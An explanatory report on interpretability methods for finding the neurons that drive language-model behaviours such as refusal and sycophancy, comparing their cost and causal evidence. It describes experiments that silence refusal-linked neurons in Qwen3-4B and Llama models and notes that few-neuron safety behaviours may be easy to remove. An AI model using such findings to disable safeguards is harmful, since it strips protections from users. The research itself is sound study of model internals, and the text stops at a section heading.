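# Locating the neurons that drive a language model's behaviour: what probing, sparse autoencoders, activation patching, circuit discovery and gradients each cost and prove

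## Neurons, causes and the four requirements

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its outputs. One branch looks for the neurons (individual hidden units) that make a language model behave in a particular way, such as refusing a harmful request or agreeing with a user's mistake. Often these are a few dozen among hundreds of thousands. Some methods train a small classifier on the model's internal numbers, some use calculus to estimate every unit's influence at once, and others change a unit while the model is running and measure the effect on the output. The methods differ widely in how much computation they need and in what their results prove. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) argued that no existing method is low-compute, causal, task-specific and diagnostic at the same time, and offered a new one that they said meets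 all four requirements.

Auditors want to know which neurons a safety behaviour depends on because, if there are very few, the behaviour may be easy to remove. Operators could monitor those neurons while the model is in use. Developers hope to correct faults by editing a few neurons instead of retraining the whole model.

### Inside a transformer layer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers with the same design. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then adds to that vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. A final matrix, the unembedding, converts the result into logits. In Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from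 Alibaba, the residual stream is 2,560 numbers wide, according to the configuration file that Qwen publishes.

Each layer makes two additions. The first comes from attention, which computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and copies a weighted mix of their information into the current token's stream. The second comes from the feed-forward layer (also called the MLP), which works on one token's vector at a time. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) draws the line in the same place: attention heads carry information across residual streams, while MLP layers compute within one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the whole layer as two sums, leaving aside the normalisation steps that rescale the vector along the way:

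stream after attention = stream before + attention output

stream after the layer = stream after attention + feed-forward output

Because layers only add to the vector, the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and every block's contribution. A researcher can therefore ask how much each block contributed to a logit. A later layer can still cancel an earlier contribution by adding its opposite.

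Neurons sit inside the feed-forward layer. In Qwen3-4B this layer expands the 2,560 numbers of the stream into 9,728 hidden units, applies a nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to 2,560. Each of the 9,728 units is a neuron. Liu and colleagues give the formula for its activation in models of this type:

*a* = σ(*g* · *h*) × (*u* · *h*)

Here *h* is the vector that enters the layer, *g* and *u* are two lists of weights that belong to this neuron, and σ is a smooth function that stays near zero for strongly negative inputs and lets strongly positive ones through. A dot product such as *u* · *h* is large when *h* points in the same direction as *u*, so the neuron detects some pattern in the stream. The neuron also has its own column in a second matrix, the down-projection. It adds *a* times that column to the stream, and the feed-forward layer's output is the sum of these products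 over all 9,728 neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) relates this to a lookup memory, with the detecting weights as keys and the columns as values.

A neuron's column is fixed once training ends, and only its activation varies from token to token. Suppose that the column, passed through the unembedding, raises the logit of "Sorry" by 0.3 and lowers the logit of "Sure" by 0.1 for each unit of activation. Ignoring normalisation, an activation of 5 then directly raises the logit of "Sorry" by 2 relative to that of "Sure". The neuron's output also enters the input of every later layer, where it can change other neurons and the attention pattern, so its total effect may be larger or smaller than 2, or have the opposite sign.

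Qwen3-4B has 36 layers of 9,728 neurons each, or 350,208 neurons in total. Each neuron has a separate activation at every token, so a prompt of a hundred tokens produces about 35 million activations.

*The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), uses "neuron" more broadly, for any single coordinate of a hidden vector, including the coordinates of the residual stream and of the attention output. The narrower meaning is one feed-forward unit measured after the nonlinearity. The *Primer* gives an argument for this meaning, which is that the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, making a single unit more likely to mean something by itself.

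This report measures the computation each method needs in forward and backward passes. A forward pass is one run of the model on an input. A backward pass starts from *F*, a single number computed from the logits that stands for the behaviour under study, such as the score of "Sorry" minus the score of "Sure". It works back through the layers to compute the gradient of *F*, which is how fast *F* would change if each activation moved by a tiny amount. One backward pass gives this slope for all 350,208 neurons. The computer must also keep the intermediate results of the forward pass, and Liu and colleagues put the memory needed for gradient methods at about three times what forward passes alone take.

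### Encoding, responding and driving

People who say that a neuron is "for" refusal may mean any of three things. A neuron encodes refusal if its activation alone predicts, better than chance, whether the model will refuse. It responds to the harmfulness of a request if its activation changes when a harmful request replaces a harmless one that is otherwise alike. It drives refusal if forcing its activation to another value, without changing the prompt, changes the model's tendency to refuse.

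A neuron can encode a behaviour without driving it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual reason, which is a common cause. An earlier layer represents some other concept, and that concept affects both the activations under study and whether the model refuses. The activations then predict refusal very well, but changing them has no effect on it. Testing many neurons also produces false positives. If a researcher compares all 350,208 neurons with a random label and accepts any correlation that chance would produce one time in a hundred, about 3,500 neurons will pass. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) likens such false positives to the "dead salmon" of brain imaging, a scan that seemed to show activity in a dead fish because the analysis tested thousands of points without correcting for their number.

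Responding is harder to tell apart from driving, because it already involves an experiment. The researcher changes the prompt and the neuron's activation changes. This shows that the prompt affects the neuron, but leaves open whether the neuron affects the output. Liu and colleagues met such a case when they silenced 200 neurons that react strongly to the difference between English and Chinese prompts, and the model's answers to English prompts contained no Chinese.

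The definition of driving therefore has to rest on intervention. Mueller and colleagues use a quantity from causal mediation analysis, the indirect effect. For a neuron with activation *a* on prompt *x*, it is

effect = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*, with do(*a* = *a*′))

The "do" means that the experimenter sets the neuron's activation to *a*′ during the run, a value it would not have taken on this prompt, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. A neuron drives the behaviour if this difference is clearly nonzero over the prompts tested.

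The result depends on the replacement value. It can be taken from another prompt, averaged over many prompts, or set to zero, and Mueller and colleagues warn that these choices pick out different components. If a neuron has the same activation on every prompt, swapping in its value from another prompt changes nothing, but setting it to zero may disrupt the behaviour because later layers were trained with its contribution always present. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of hidden reasoning in a chess-playing model, treats any single type of intervention as weak evidence because the effect might come from side effects of that particular corruption, so it applies six types to the same internal states.

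Joshi and colleagues use a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to explain what each kind of evidence can support. Associations are on the lowest rung, interventions are on the second, and counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in one specific case, are at the top. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. If a classifier predicts refusal from a layer's activations, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. That result doesn't establish that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the model's refusals). The claim that neurons "drive" a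 behaviour therefore covers only one metric, one set of prompts and one way of intervening.

### The four requirements

Liu and colleagues call a method "cheap" if ranking all the neurons takes the same number of passes however many neurons there are. This count excludes the experiments that later confirm the ranking. Their own method takes two forward passes per prompt, or 32 for the 16 prompts they used on Qwen3-4B, plus about 150 for confirmation. Testing the neurons one at a time would take one forward pass per neuron per prompt, or about 5.6 million for the same prompts.

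They call a method causal if intervention validates its results. This is the loosest of the four definitions, because it leaves open whether interventions must produce the ranking or need only check the top few neurons afterwards.

A ranking must be task-specific, meaning that it ranks neurons by their role in the behaviour the researcher chose. If the researcher switches from studying refusal to studying agreement with false statements, the top neurons should change too, except where the two behaviours use the same neurons. A method fails this requirement if it returns the same generally important neurons for every behaviour.

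The last requirement is that a method be diagnostic, meaning that it supplies a number that predicts, before anyone silences a neuron, whether the top fifty neurons in its ranking will matter. The ranking alone can't show this, because every ranking has a top fifty, even when no small group of neurons controls the behaviour. The prediction saves little computing time, since the whole check takes only around 150 passes. A warning that the top fifty won't matter is more useful if it also indicates where the behaviour does come from, such as attention.

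### The comparison of April 2026

Liu and colleagues support their claim with a table of six methods. Probing trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict a property from the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary. Activation patching replaces a unit's activation with its value from a different prompt and measures the change in *F*. ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) applies such replacements step by step to the connections between units and prunes those that prove unimportant. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual input. The sixth method is Liu and colleagues' own. For comparison, the last column below lists the ratings that Zhang and colleagues assign to the same family of methods or the nearest one.

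| Method | Cost (Liu and colleagues) | Causal | Task-specific | Causal strength; cost (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | train a classifier | no | yes | weak; medium |
| Sparse autoencoders | train an autoencoder | no | no | no rating |
| Activation patching | one forward pass per unit | yes | partly | strong; high |
| ACDC | iterative | yes | yes | strong; high |
| Integrated gradients | several backward passes | yes | no | moderate; medium |
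| Perturbation probing | two forward passes | yes | yes | no rating |

Researchers with no stake in the new method support much of this. Mueller and colleagues also class sparse autoencoders as correlational, and they say that probes return many false positives and that exhaustive patching takes one forward pass per unit. Joshi and colleagues place sparse autoencoders on the lowest rung of the ladder and circuit discovery on the middle one.

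The "yes" for integrated gradients in the causal column is harder to justify. Mueller and colleagues call gradient attributions "technically not causal", since a gradient is a local slope that misses nonlinear effects and is computed without changing the neuron. If "causal" means that the ranking comes from interventions, integrated gradients should have a "no", and so should perturbation probing, which ranks neurons from the model's fixed weights and two ordinary runs. If it means that someone can confirm the ranking by intervention later, probes and autoencoders should also have a "yes", because researchers run such checks on both. The column is consistent if a method counts as causal when its score estimates how much *F* would change. But then the score from integrated gradients is an estimate about the chosen *F*, and it is hard to see why the next column lists the method as not task-specific.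 Liu and colleagues answer that gradients pick out neurons that are important to the output whatever the task. Comparing gradient rankings across several behaviours would test this claim.

The mark for patching is also odd. ACDC is built out of patching and uses the same kind of metric, yet it gets full credit for being task-specific and patching gets half. The table also has no row for attribution patching, an obvious competitor. This method multiplies each neuron's gradient by the difference in its activation between two prompts to estimate all the patching effects at once. Mueller and colleagues say it takes a fixed number of forward and backward passes, which would meet the low-compute requirement if backward passes are allowed.

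Liu and colleagues graded their own method alongside its rivals, and theirs is the only row without a bad mark. They reported some unwelcome results, including that gradient methods found more effective neurons than theirs on both Llama models they tried, but they also chose the table's columns. The two columns left out above record whether a method works without training and whether it also supplies a direction for steering the model, and only perturbation probing has a "yes" for steering. They claim in the introduction that earlier methods give no advance warning, which is a quarter of their argument, but the table has no column for diagnosis.

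## Turning the behaviour into a number and choosing the prompts

Before any method can rank neurons, the researcher has to choose a formula for *F* and a set of prompts to compute it on. Both choices affect which neurons rank highest.

### The logit difference

Subject-verb agreement makes a simple example. After "The parents", a competent model should prefer "are" to "is". The researcher runs the model on those two words, reads the two logits for the next token and subtracts:

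*F* = logit("are") − logit("is")

If the logits are 14 and 9, *F* is 5. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this metric on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, with four kinds of sentence. Some are harder than "The parents". In "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb must agree with "athlete", although "managers" is closer.

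The model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials over the vocabulary. That sum is the same for both words, so *F* equals the natural logarithm of P("are") / P("is"). An *F* of 5 means that "are" is about 148 times as probable as "is".

*F* is a better measure than the probability of "are", which distorts the contributions of individual neurons. Contributions to the residual stream add up, so a neuron that directly adds 2 to *F* adds 2 whatever the other neurons do, normalisation aside. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the same 2 logits can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Subtracting the logits also cancels the contributions of neurons that raise both verbs equally, such as one that detects that a verb is due.

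Probabilities also can't fall below zero. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has two attention heads that push against the right answer ("Mary") in sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, changed the second "John" to "Mary" and then restored the original activations one head at a time. In the changed sentence, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a head could lower it by at most 0.03 on average, and the probability metric missed one of the two heads. Using the logit difference instead revealed both.

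Refusal has no single pair of answer words, so Liu and colleagues define *F* as the mean logit of tokens such as "I" and "Sorry" minus the mean logit of tokens such as "Sure" and "Here". For agreement with false statements, the two sets of tokens are just "No" and "Yes". A researcher can build these small sets by generating a few replies and noting how they begin. For 94–100% of harmful prompts in three model families, the sign of *F* correctly predicted whether the model would refuse.

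Small changes to the formula can change the result. Liu and colleagues define *F* with averages, but one of their tables uses the highest logit in each set instead. In that table, silencing the top fifty neurons lowers the gap by 49%, while in another table it lowers the gap by 64% on the same 16 prompts. They don't explain the discrepancy, but the different formula may be the reason.

A logit difference can also fall because the right answer's logit drops or because the wrong answer's rises. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) separated the two cases with two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. *F* was the logit of the final answer minus that of the intermediate one. Yavuz gave twelve neurons the activations they have on the simpler question about the main character. Across three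 small models, this typically lowered the final answer's logit by 3.7 and raised the intermediate answer's by 4.1. Setting another group of twelve to zero lowered the final answer's logit by 5.4 and raised the intermediate answer's by only 2.7. The first intervention steers the model towards "Simba", while the second mostly lowers the logit for "Scar". Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking each logit separately because an intervention that breaks the model makes its predictions more uniform, which shrinks any logit difference.

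### Where the metric and the behaviour come apart

Which neurons a search finds depends on the choice of answer tokens. When Liu and colleagues cut the set of compliance tokens from five to two, 78–86% of the top fifty neurons stayed the same. Expanding the refusal set from one token to three kept 54%, and replacing the refusal token with a different one kept only 30%. They consider this appropriate because a different token defines a different quantity. But a reader who hears "refusal neurons" will not expect most of the list to change when the refusal opens with a different word.

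Silencing the neurons reveals the same limitation. Liu and colleagues silenced the top fifty refusal neurons in Qwen3-4B and sent the model 520 harmful requests. The form of the reply changed for 80% of the requests, but only three replies complied, all with disclaimers. Most often, a warning that the request was illegal replaced a stock phrase about being unable to help. Liu and colleagues conclude that these neurons control the refusal template, not whether the model refuses, which is about what one would expect from an *F* built from opening words.

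In a smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, they silenced ten neurons linked to correcting false statements, then asked it to confirm that London is the capital of France. The reply opened with "Yes, that is correct" and then gave the capital as Paris. A first-token metric would count this as agreement with the mistake.

In some models, the decision to refuse comes after the first token. Llama-3.1-8B tends to open its refusals with "I can't provide". Liu and colleagues found a separate set of fifty neurons for each token of this phrase and silenced each set in turn. Silencing the set for "I" produced compliance on none of 16 prompts, while silencing the set for the "'t" in "can't" produced compliance on 14. The sets shared at most five neurons. Silencing all of them together produced compliance on only one prompt.

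The first word of a model's solution to a maths problem is a poor predictor of whether the solution will be correct. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, forced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to begin its solutions to school maths problems with its twentieth most likely first token, which it would normally pick about once in 77,000 tries. The model still solved 85.4% of the problems, compared with 87.7% when it began with its most likely token. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports a similar problem with multiple-choice questions, where the first-token probabilities of instruction-tuned models are a very poor guide to the answers the models write out.

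When the two competing answers are known in full, a researcher can score them whole. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of models that read values off bar charts, uses

*S*(answer) = log P(first token) + log P(second token, given the first) + …

and takes *F* as *S*(original answer) − *S*(counterfactual answer), so that a number several tokens long does not shrink to its first token. One forward pass is enough to score a given answer, because all its tokens are known in advance. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) distinguishes this kind of whole-sequence comparison from one that adds up the effects position by position, assuming that the model has produced the right tokens so far. Whole-answer scores need a fixed text, though, and a refusal can take thousands of forms. For such behaviours the researcher still has to generate replies and classify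 them.

*F* can also fall a lot without changing anything the user sees. Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B 16 prompts containing false claims and silenced up to 200 neurons. The score gap between "No" and "Yes" fell by 30%, but the model still corrected all 16 claims. If the model always picks the top-scoring token, it answers "No" whether the gap is 10 or 7, and can answer "Yes" only once the gap drops below zero. When the gap starts close to zero, silencing a few neurons is enough to change the answer. Silencing five neurons in Qwen3.5-2B cut the number of corrections from 14 to 4 out of 16.

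Heimersheim and Nanda advise searching with a continuous metric, because it picks up the partial effects of neurons that don't change the answer on their own. They consider accuracy suitable for confirming a result. Yavuz used both kinds of measure. The *F* of the two-step questions changed sign in 28 of 32 cases, and in 26 cases the generated text then began with the intermediate answer.

### Contrast pairs

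A contrast pair is two prompts that differ only in what should change the behaviour. If the original prompt is "The parents", the counterfactual is "The parent", which should be followed by "is". Arora and colleagues used 300 such pairs to rank units and another 40 to test the result.

Comparing two prompts misses whatever they share. Yavuz demonstrated this on Qwen3-0.6B with two-option questions about capital cities. Setting twelve selected neurons to zero lowered *F* by 27%, but replacing their activations with those from other capital questions hardly changed it. The neurons' activations are nearly the same on every question, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carry information specific to Paris.

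The choice of counterfactual therefore decides what the search can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" picks out the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian translation picks out those that track the language. Four of the variants they list for the sentence about John and Mary appear below. The original has the names in the order John, Mary, John, and the right answer is "Mary".

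| Names in the counterfactual | Right answer | What the pair isolates |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | John | who receives the gift, and where that name stands |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | who receives the gift, with the position unchanged |
| John and Alice … John | Alice | where the model represents the names themselves |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | none | everything the task uses |

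*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), says that the counterfactual "defines the task to a large extent", and uses a random name as its example. If the counterfactual makes Mary the giver, "John" becomes the right answer, so *F* is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and the model has to work out who is giving. If the counterfactual replaces Mary with Alice, *F* is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "Alice". Alice does not occur in the original sentence, so a neuron that favours any name already mentioned will raise *F*, whoever is giving. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024), which *MIB* cites here, makes the same point about the replacement values used in a test.

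Zhang and Nanda measured how much the choice of which words to corrupt affects which heads a search finds. GPT-2 small has three main heads that copy the right name to the output. When the researchers corrupted the second "John", their searches found at most one of these heads, but almost every version of the search found all three when they corrupted the two names at the start instead.

Liu and colleagues' lists of refusal neurons are more stable, but they also vary. Their usual counterfactual misspells the dangerous word, turning "methamphetamine" into "metahmphetamine", which breaks it into different tokens but leaves it readable. They also tried blanking out the keywords and using topic-matched prompts. Any two of the resulting top-fifty lists shared 31 to 36 neurons, so roughly a third of each list depended on the choice of counterfactual.

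The wording of the original prompts also matters. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 versions of four tasks, keeping the rule the same and varying the syntax, complexity or subject matter. They searched for a circuit (a subset of the model's components and connections) on each version and tested it on the others. For only 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, each version's circuit also worked on the other. In one task, the prompt listed objects and the boxes that held them. A circuit found with questions about the first box reproduced 93% of the model's preference for the right answer on those questions, but 27% on questions about the eighth box.

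Different sets of neurons may still do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) varied only how common the words were in a copying task. The circuits differed in structure but worked on each other's inputs, and in all but the smallest of five models a shared core recovered at least 99% of their performance. A smaller test on subject-verb agreement gave the same pattern. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four kinds of counterfactual in protein models and found that the choice affected the size of the circuit more than the underlying mechanism. Rai and colleagues changed the structure of the problem, a bigger change than swapping rare words for common ones, and also judged the circuits by whether they carried over. Testing whether a circuit carries over is more informative than counting shared units, and until someone has done so, a list of neurons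 from one template supports a claim about that template only.

When a behaviour has no natural counterfactual, Arora and colleagues compare each neuron's activation with zero, which brings neurons whose activation never changes back into the ranking.

### A toy network with a known answer

In a real model nobody knows in advance which neurons matter. A made-up network of five neurons, A to E, is small enough to check by hand:

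*F* = 3B + 2·min(C, 1) + 2·(D + E − D·E)

| Neuron | Original prompt | Counterfactual | Part in *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | none |
| B | 1 | 0 | linear |
| C | 4 | 0 | saturates at 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | backed up by E |
| E | 1 | 0 | backed up by D |

On the original prompt *F* is 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, and on the counterfactual it is 0.

A separates the two prompts perfectly but does not appear in the formula, so it encodes the behaviour without driving it, like the language neurons that Liu and colleagues silenced without effect. B is the simplest case, since each unit of its activation adds 3 to *F*.

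C contributes to *F* through min(C, 1), the smaller of C and 1. It adds 2 to *F* once its activation reaches 1, and further increases have no effect. Its activation is 4 on the original prompt, so a small change in C doesn't affect *F*, but removing C lowers *F* by 2.

The expression D + E − D·E equals 1 if at least one neuron is at 1, and 0 if both are at 0. It is an arithmetic version of "or", so either neuron can supply the full 2 points alone. Heimersheim and Nanda describe similar backups in real models, such as the heads in GPT-2 small that took over part of the work when researchers silenced the name-copying heads. Such backups usually make up for only part of the loss, about 70% in one study they cite.

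It is unclear how common pairs like D and E are among neurons. On Yavuz's two-step questions, only 22 of 2,112 pairs had a joint effect that clearly differed from the sum of their separate effects. But Yavuz chose the neurons by their individual effects, measured or estimated, so a pair in which neither neuron matters alone would rarely have been selected.

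## Choosing the unit: single neurons or sparse autoencoder features

Each neuron in the toy network has at most one function. In a real model, a neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which researchers call polysemanticity, and one concept is often spread over many neurons. Many researchers concluded from polysemanticity that the neuron is the wrong unit to rank. Silencing a neuron that helps with refusals may also damage unrelated behaviour, and ranking neurons by their effect on refusal would not reveal that damage.

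Arora and colleagues found neurons of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B. One in layer 19 activates negatively on English plural subjects such as "they" and positively on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Another, in layer 30, activates positively on "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. The activation can have either sign because it is a product whose second factor, *u* · *h*, can be negative.

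The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more concepts than its vectors have coordinates by giving each concept a direction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write an activation vector *x* as

*x* = *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*f*ₘ

Each *f* is the direction of one concept, and each *a* is that concept's strength. There are far more directions than coordinates, so they can't all be at right angles to each other, and some overlap. The overlaps cause little interference as long as nearly all the strengths are zero on any given token. If models work like this, a single coordinate carries a small part of many concepts, so a direction is a better unit than a coordinate.

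### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions and their strengths from the activations alone. It has two parts:

encoder: *z* = φ(*Wx* + *b*)

decoder: *x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ + *c*

The encoder computes one number for each entry in the dictionary, called a latent, and the function φ sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction *d* by its activation *z*, then adds the results and a constant *c* to get *x̂*, an approximation of *x*. Korznikov and colleagues trained such dictionaries with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model whose residual stream has 2,304 numbers.

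Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + … + |*z*ₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, so training favours having only a few latents active, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some newer designs enforce sparsity differently, such as by keeping only the *k* largest latents on each token (TopK).

The reconstruction is never perfect. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) write the original activation as *x* = *x̂* + ε, where *x̂* is the reconstruction and ε is the error. In their dictionaries, ε accounted for 1–15% of the variance. When researchers edit one latent during a run, they usually add ε back afterwards so that the activation differs from the original only by that edit.

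An SAE yields thousands of candidate concepts without anyone labelling data or guessing what the model represents. A researcher reads the texts on which a latent is most active, or has a language model read them, and then names the latent. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes an SAE as a set of linear probes whose labels nobody knows yet.

However, the loss does not include *F*. A direction that accounts for a lot of variance gets a latent even if it has no effect on refusal, while one that accounts for little can end up in ε even if refusal depends on it. Training also involves no interventions, so it provides no evidence that a latent drives anything.

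Most researchers train SAEs on the residual stream or on the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers, so they don't get a list of neurons. To trace a latent back to neurons, they would still have to find which ones write in its direction, for example by comparing that direction with each neuron's column in the down-projection.

A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts a feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input, using sparse latents. It therefore approximates the layer's computation, whereas an SAE only re-expresses a vector. A cross-layer transcoder also predicts contributions to later layers.

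### One latent for five neurons

In the toy network, all five neurons are active on the original prompt and at zero on the counterfactual. Suppose the original has a plural subject, the counterfactual has a singular one, and someone trains an SAE on the five activations. A single latent, "plural", can reconstruct the activations on both prompts perfectly. Its decoder weights for neurons A to E are 2, 1, 4, 1 and 1, and its activation is 1 on the original and 0 on the counterfactual.

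The sparsity penalty also favours this solution. If every latent's decoder weights have length 1, as in Marks and colleagues' dictionaries, the single latent needs an activation of √23, or about 4.8. Five latents, one for each neuron, would need activations totalling 9.

Patching the latent sends all five neurons to zero and lowers *F* from 7 to 0. An intervention therefore confirms that "plural" drives the behaviour. But the decoder weights are a poor guide to which neurons are responsible:

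| Neuron | Decoder weight | Drop in *F* when patched alone |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4 | 2 |
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0 |

A ranks second by weight, although it has no effect on *F*. B has the largest effect of any single neuron but ties for last with D and E, because the weights depend on how much each neuron varies, and B varies little. More training data would help only if it included prompts that made the neurons' activations less correlated.

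### Circuits made of latents

Marks and colleagues added the missing behaviour and causal estimate. They trained SAEs throughout Pythia-70M, a very small research model, with 64 latents per coordinate, and treated every latent and every error term as a unit of the model. For a chosen *F* and a set of contrast pairs, they used integrated gradients to estimate how much patching each unit would change *F*, and kept the units with estimates above a threshold.

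Liu and colleagues' table lists SAEs as not task-specific. This is fair for a dictionary by itself, but a ranking of latents by their estimated effect on a chosen *F* is task-specific.

Marks and colleagues tested their circuits on subject-verb agreement with two measures. Faithfulness is the share of *F* that remains when they set every unit outside the circuit to its average value. To measure completeness, they ablated the circuit itself and checked how much of *F* remained, ideally none. Fewer than 100 latents and error terms accounted for most of *F*, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Ablating a few latents eliminated the model's preference for the correct verb form, but it took hundreds of neurons to get the same effect.

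These numbers make the latents look better than they should. Each error term counts as one unit, although it is a whole vector that can contain anything the dictionary missed. Marks and colleagues say that error terms can't be fairly compared with neurons, and removing the residual-stream error terms severely disrupted the model. The comparison also excludes the hidden units inside the feed-forward layer, because its "neurons" are coordinates of the layers' output vectors.

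Their second experiment makes a better case for latents because it depended on people being able to interpret them. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. On a balanced test set, its answers matched profession only 62% of the time but matched gender 87% of the time. The researchers examined what each of the 67 latents in the classifier's circuit responded to and promoted, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and removed them. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and the match with gender fell to 54%, close to chance. Further training on the same biased data raised accuracy to 93.1%, about the same as a classifier trained on balanced data.

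They gave up on applying the same procedure to neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced data to pick the 55 neurons most responsible for the gender signal, removing those neurons raised accuracy only to 75.5%.

Marks and colleagues also ran the method without choosing a behaviour in advance. They grouped passages of text by the model's internal activity and gradients, treated each group as a behaviour, and produced thousands of circuits automatically. The circuit for one group, in which the model predicts the word "to", contained two separate routes to this prediction, one for words that can take an infinitive and one for the objects of verbs and prepositions. This approach can find behaviours that nobody had thought of, which a search starting from a hand-written *F* could not, but how to evaluate such circuits in bulk is still an open problem.

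### Neurons measured before the down-projection

Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement test with the hidden units themselves. They ranked units in Llama 3.1 8B by integrated gradients on the 300 contrast pairs described earlier, built circuits from the top of each ranking, and measured faithfulness and completeness on the 40 held-out pairs. They compared the hidden units with the coordinates of the feed-forward output, the attention output and the residual stream, and with the latents of a public set of SAEs, which have eight latents per coordinate.

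Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of feed-forward output coordinates that worked equally well. The output is a fixed linear function of the neurons' activations, so it contains no information that the neurons lack. The two differ in their axes, because each neuron has its own nonlinearity and nothing similar ties a concept to a single output coordinate. The neurons' scores also had more extreme values, so a short list of neurons captured more of the total effect. High-scoring neurons came from all depths of the model, while high-scoring output coordinates were mostly in the last two layers.

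Much of the earlier evidence against neurons therefore came from measuring at the wrong place. With integrated gradients, SAEs still gave somewhat smaller circuits. That gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to relevance patching, a gradient method that needs a single backward pass. About 200 neurons were then nearly enough to reproduce the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating them removed almost all of it. (They count the same neuron at two token positions as two.)

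The result held when the ranking of units used no counterfactual prompts. On Gemma-2-2B, neurons again gave circuits about 100 times smaller than output coordinates did, and they remained competitive with SAEs, even one with a dictionary of 65,000 latents. Gemma-2-9B showed the same pattern. All of these tests use four sentence templates for one rule of English grammar, so they provide little evidence about refusal or other behaviours with less regular wording.

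They also measure compactness, which is different from readability. A small circuit can consist of neurons that do other things elsewhere. For example, the layer-19 neuron that mixes English subjects with Spanish and Portuguese verbs has the highest score of any neuron at the subject noun in one of these circuits.

To see whether neurons could also explain a chain of reasoning, Arora and colleagues turned to the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had traced these steps in another model with cross-layer transcoders. Arora and colleagues took the sum of the five highest logits as *F* and kept the neurons that accounted for at least 0.5% of it each, which left 257. They then read machine-written descriptions of these neurons and picked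 out 23 with especially clear meanings, in six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Typical description |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | the word "capital", in English or several languages |
| State | 6 | the word "state", statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | phrases that lead up to the name of a capital |
| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un", among others |

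They multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a constant between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups (all but "state"), this changed the model's top answer in the way the group's label suggested. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. In a wider test on 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

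The researchers chose these neurons based on their descriptions and selected a multiplier for each group. The experiment shows that a few readable neurons can control the answer, but it doesn't explain what the other 234 do. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Choosing latents by their effect

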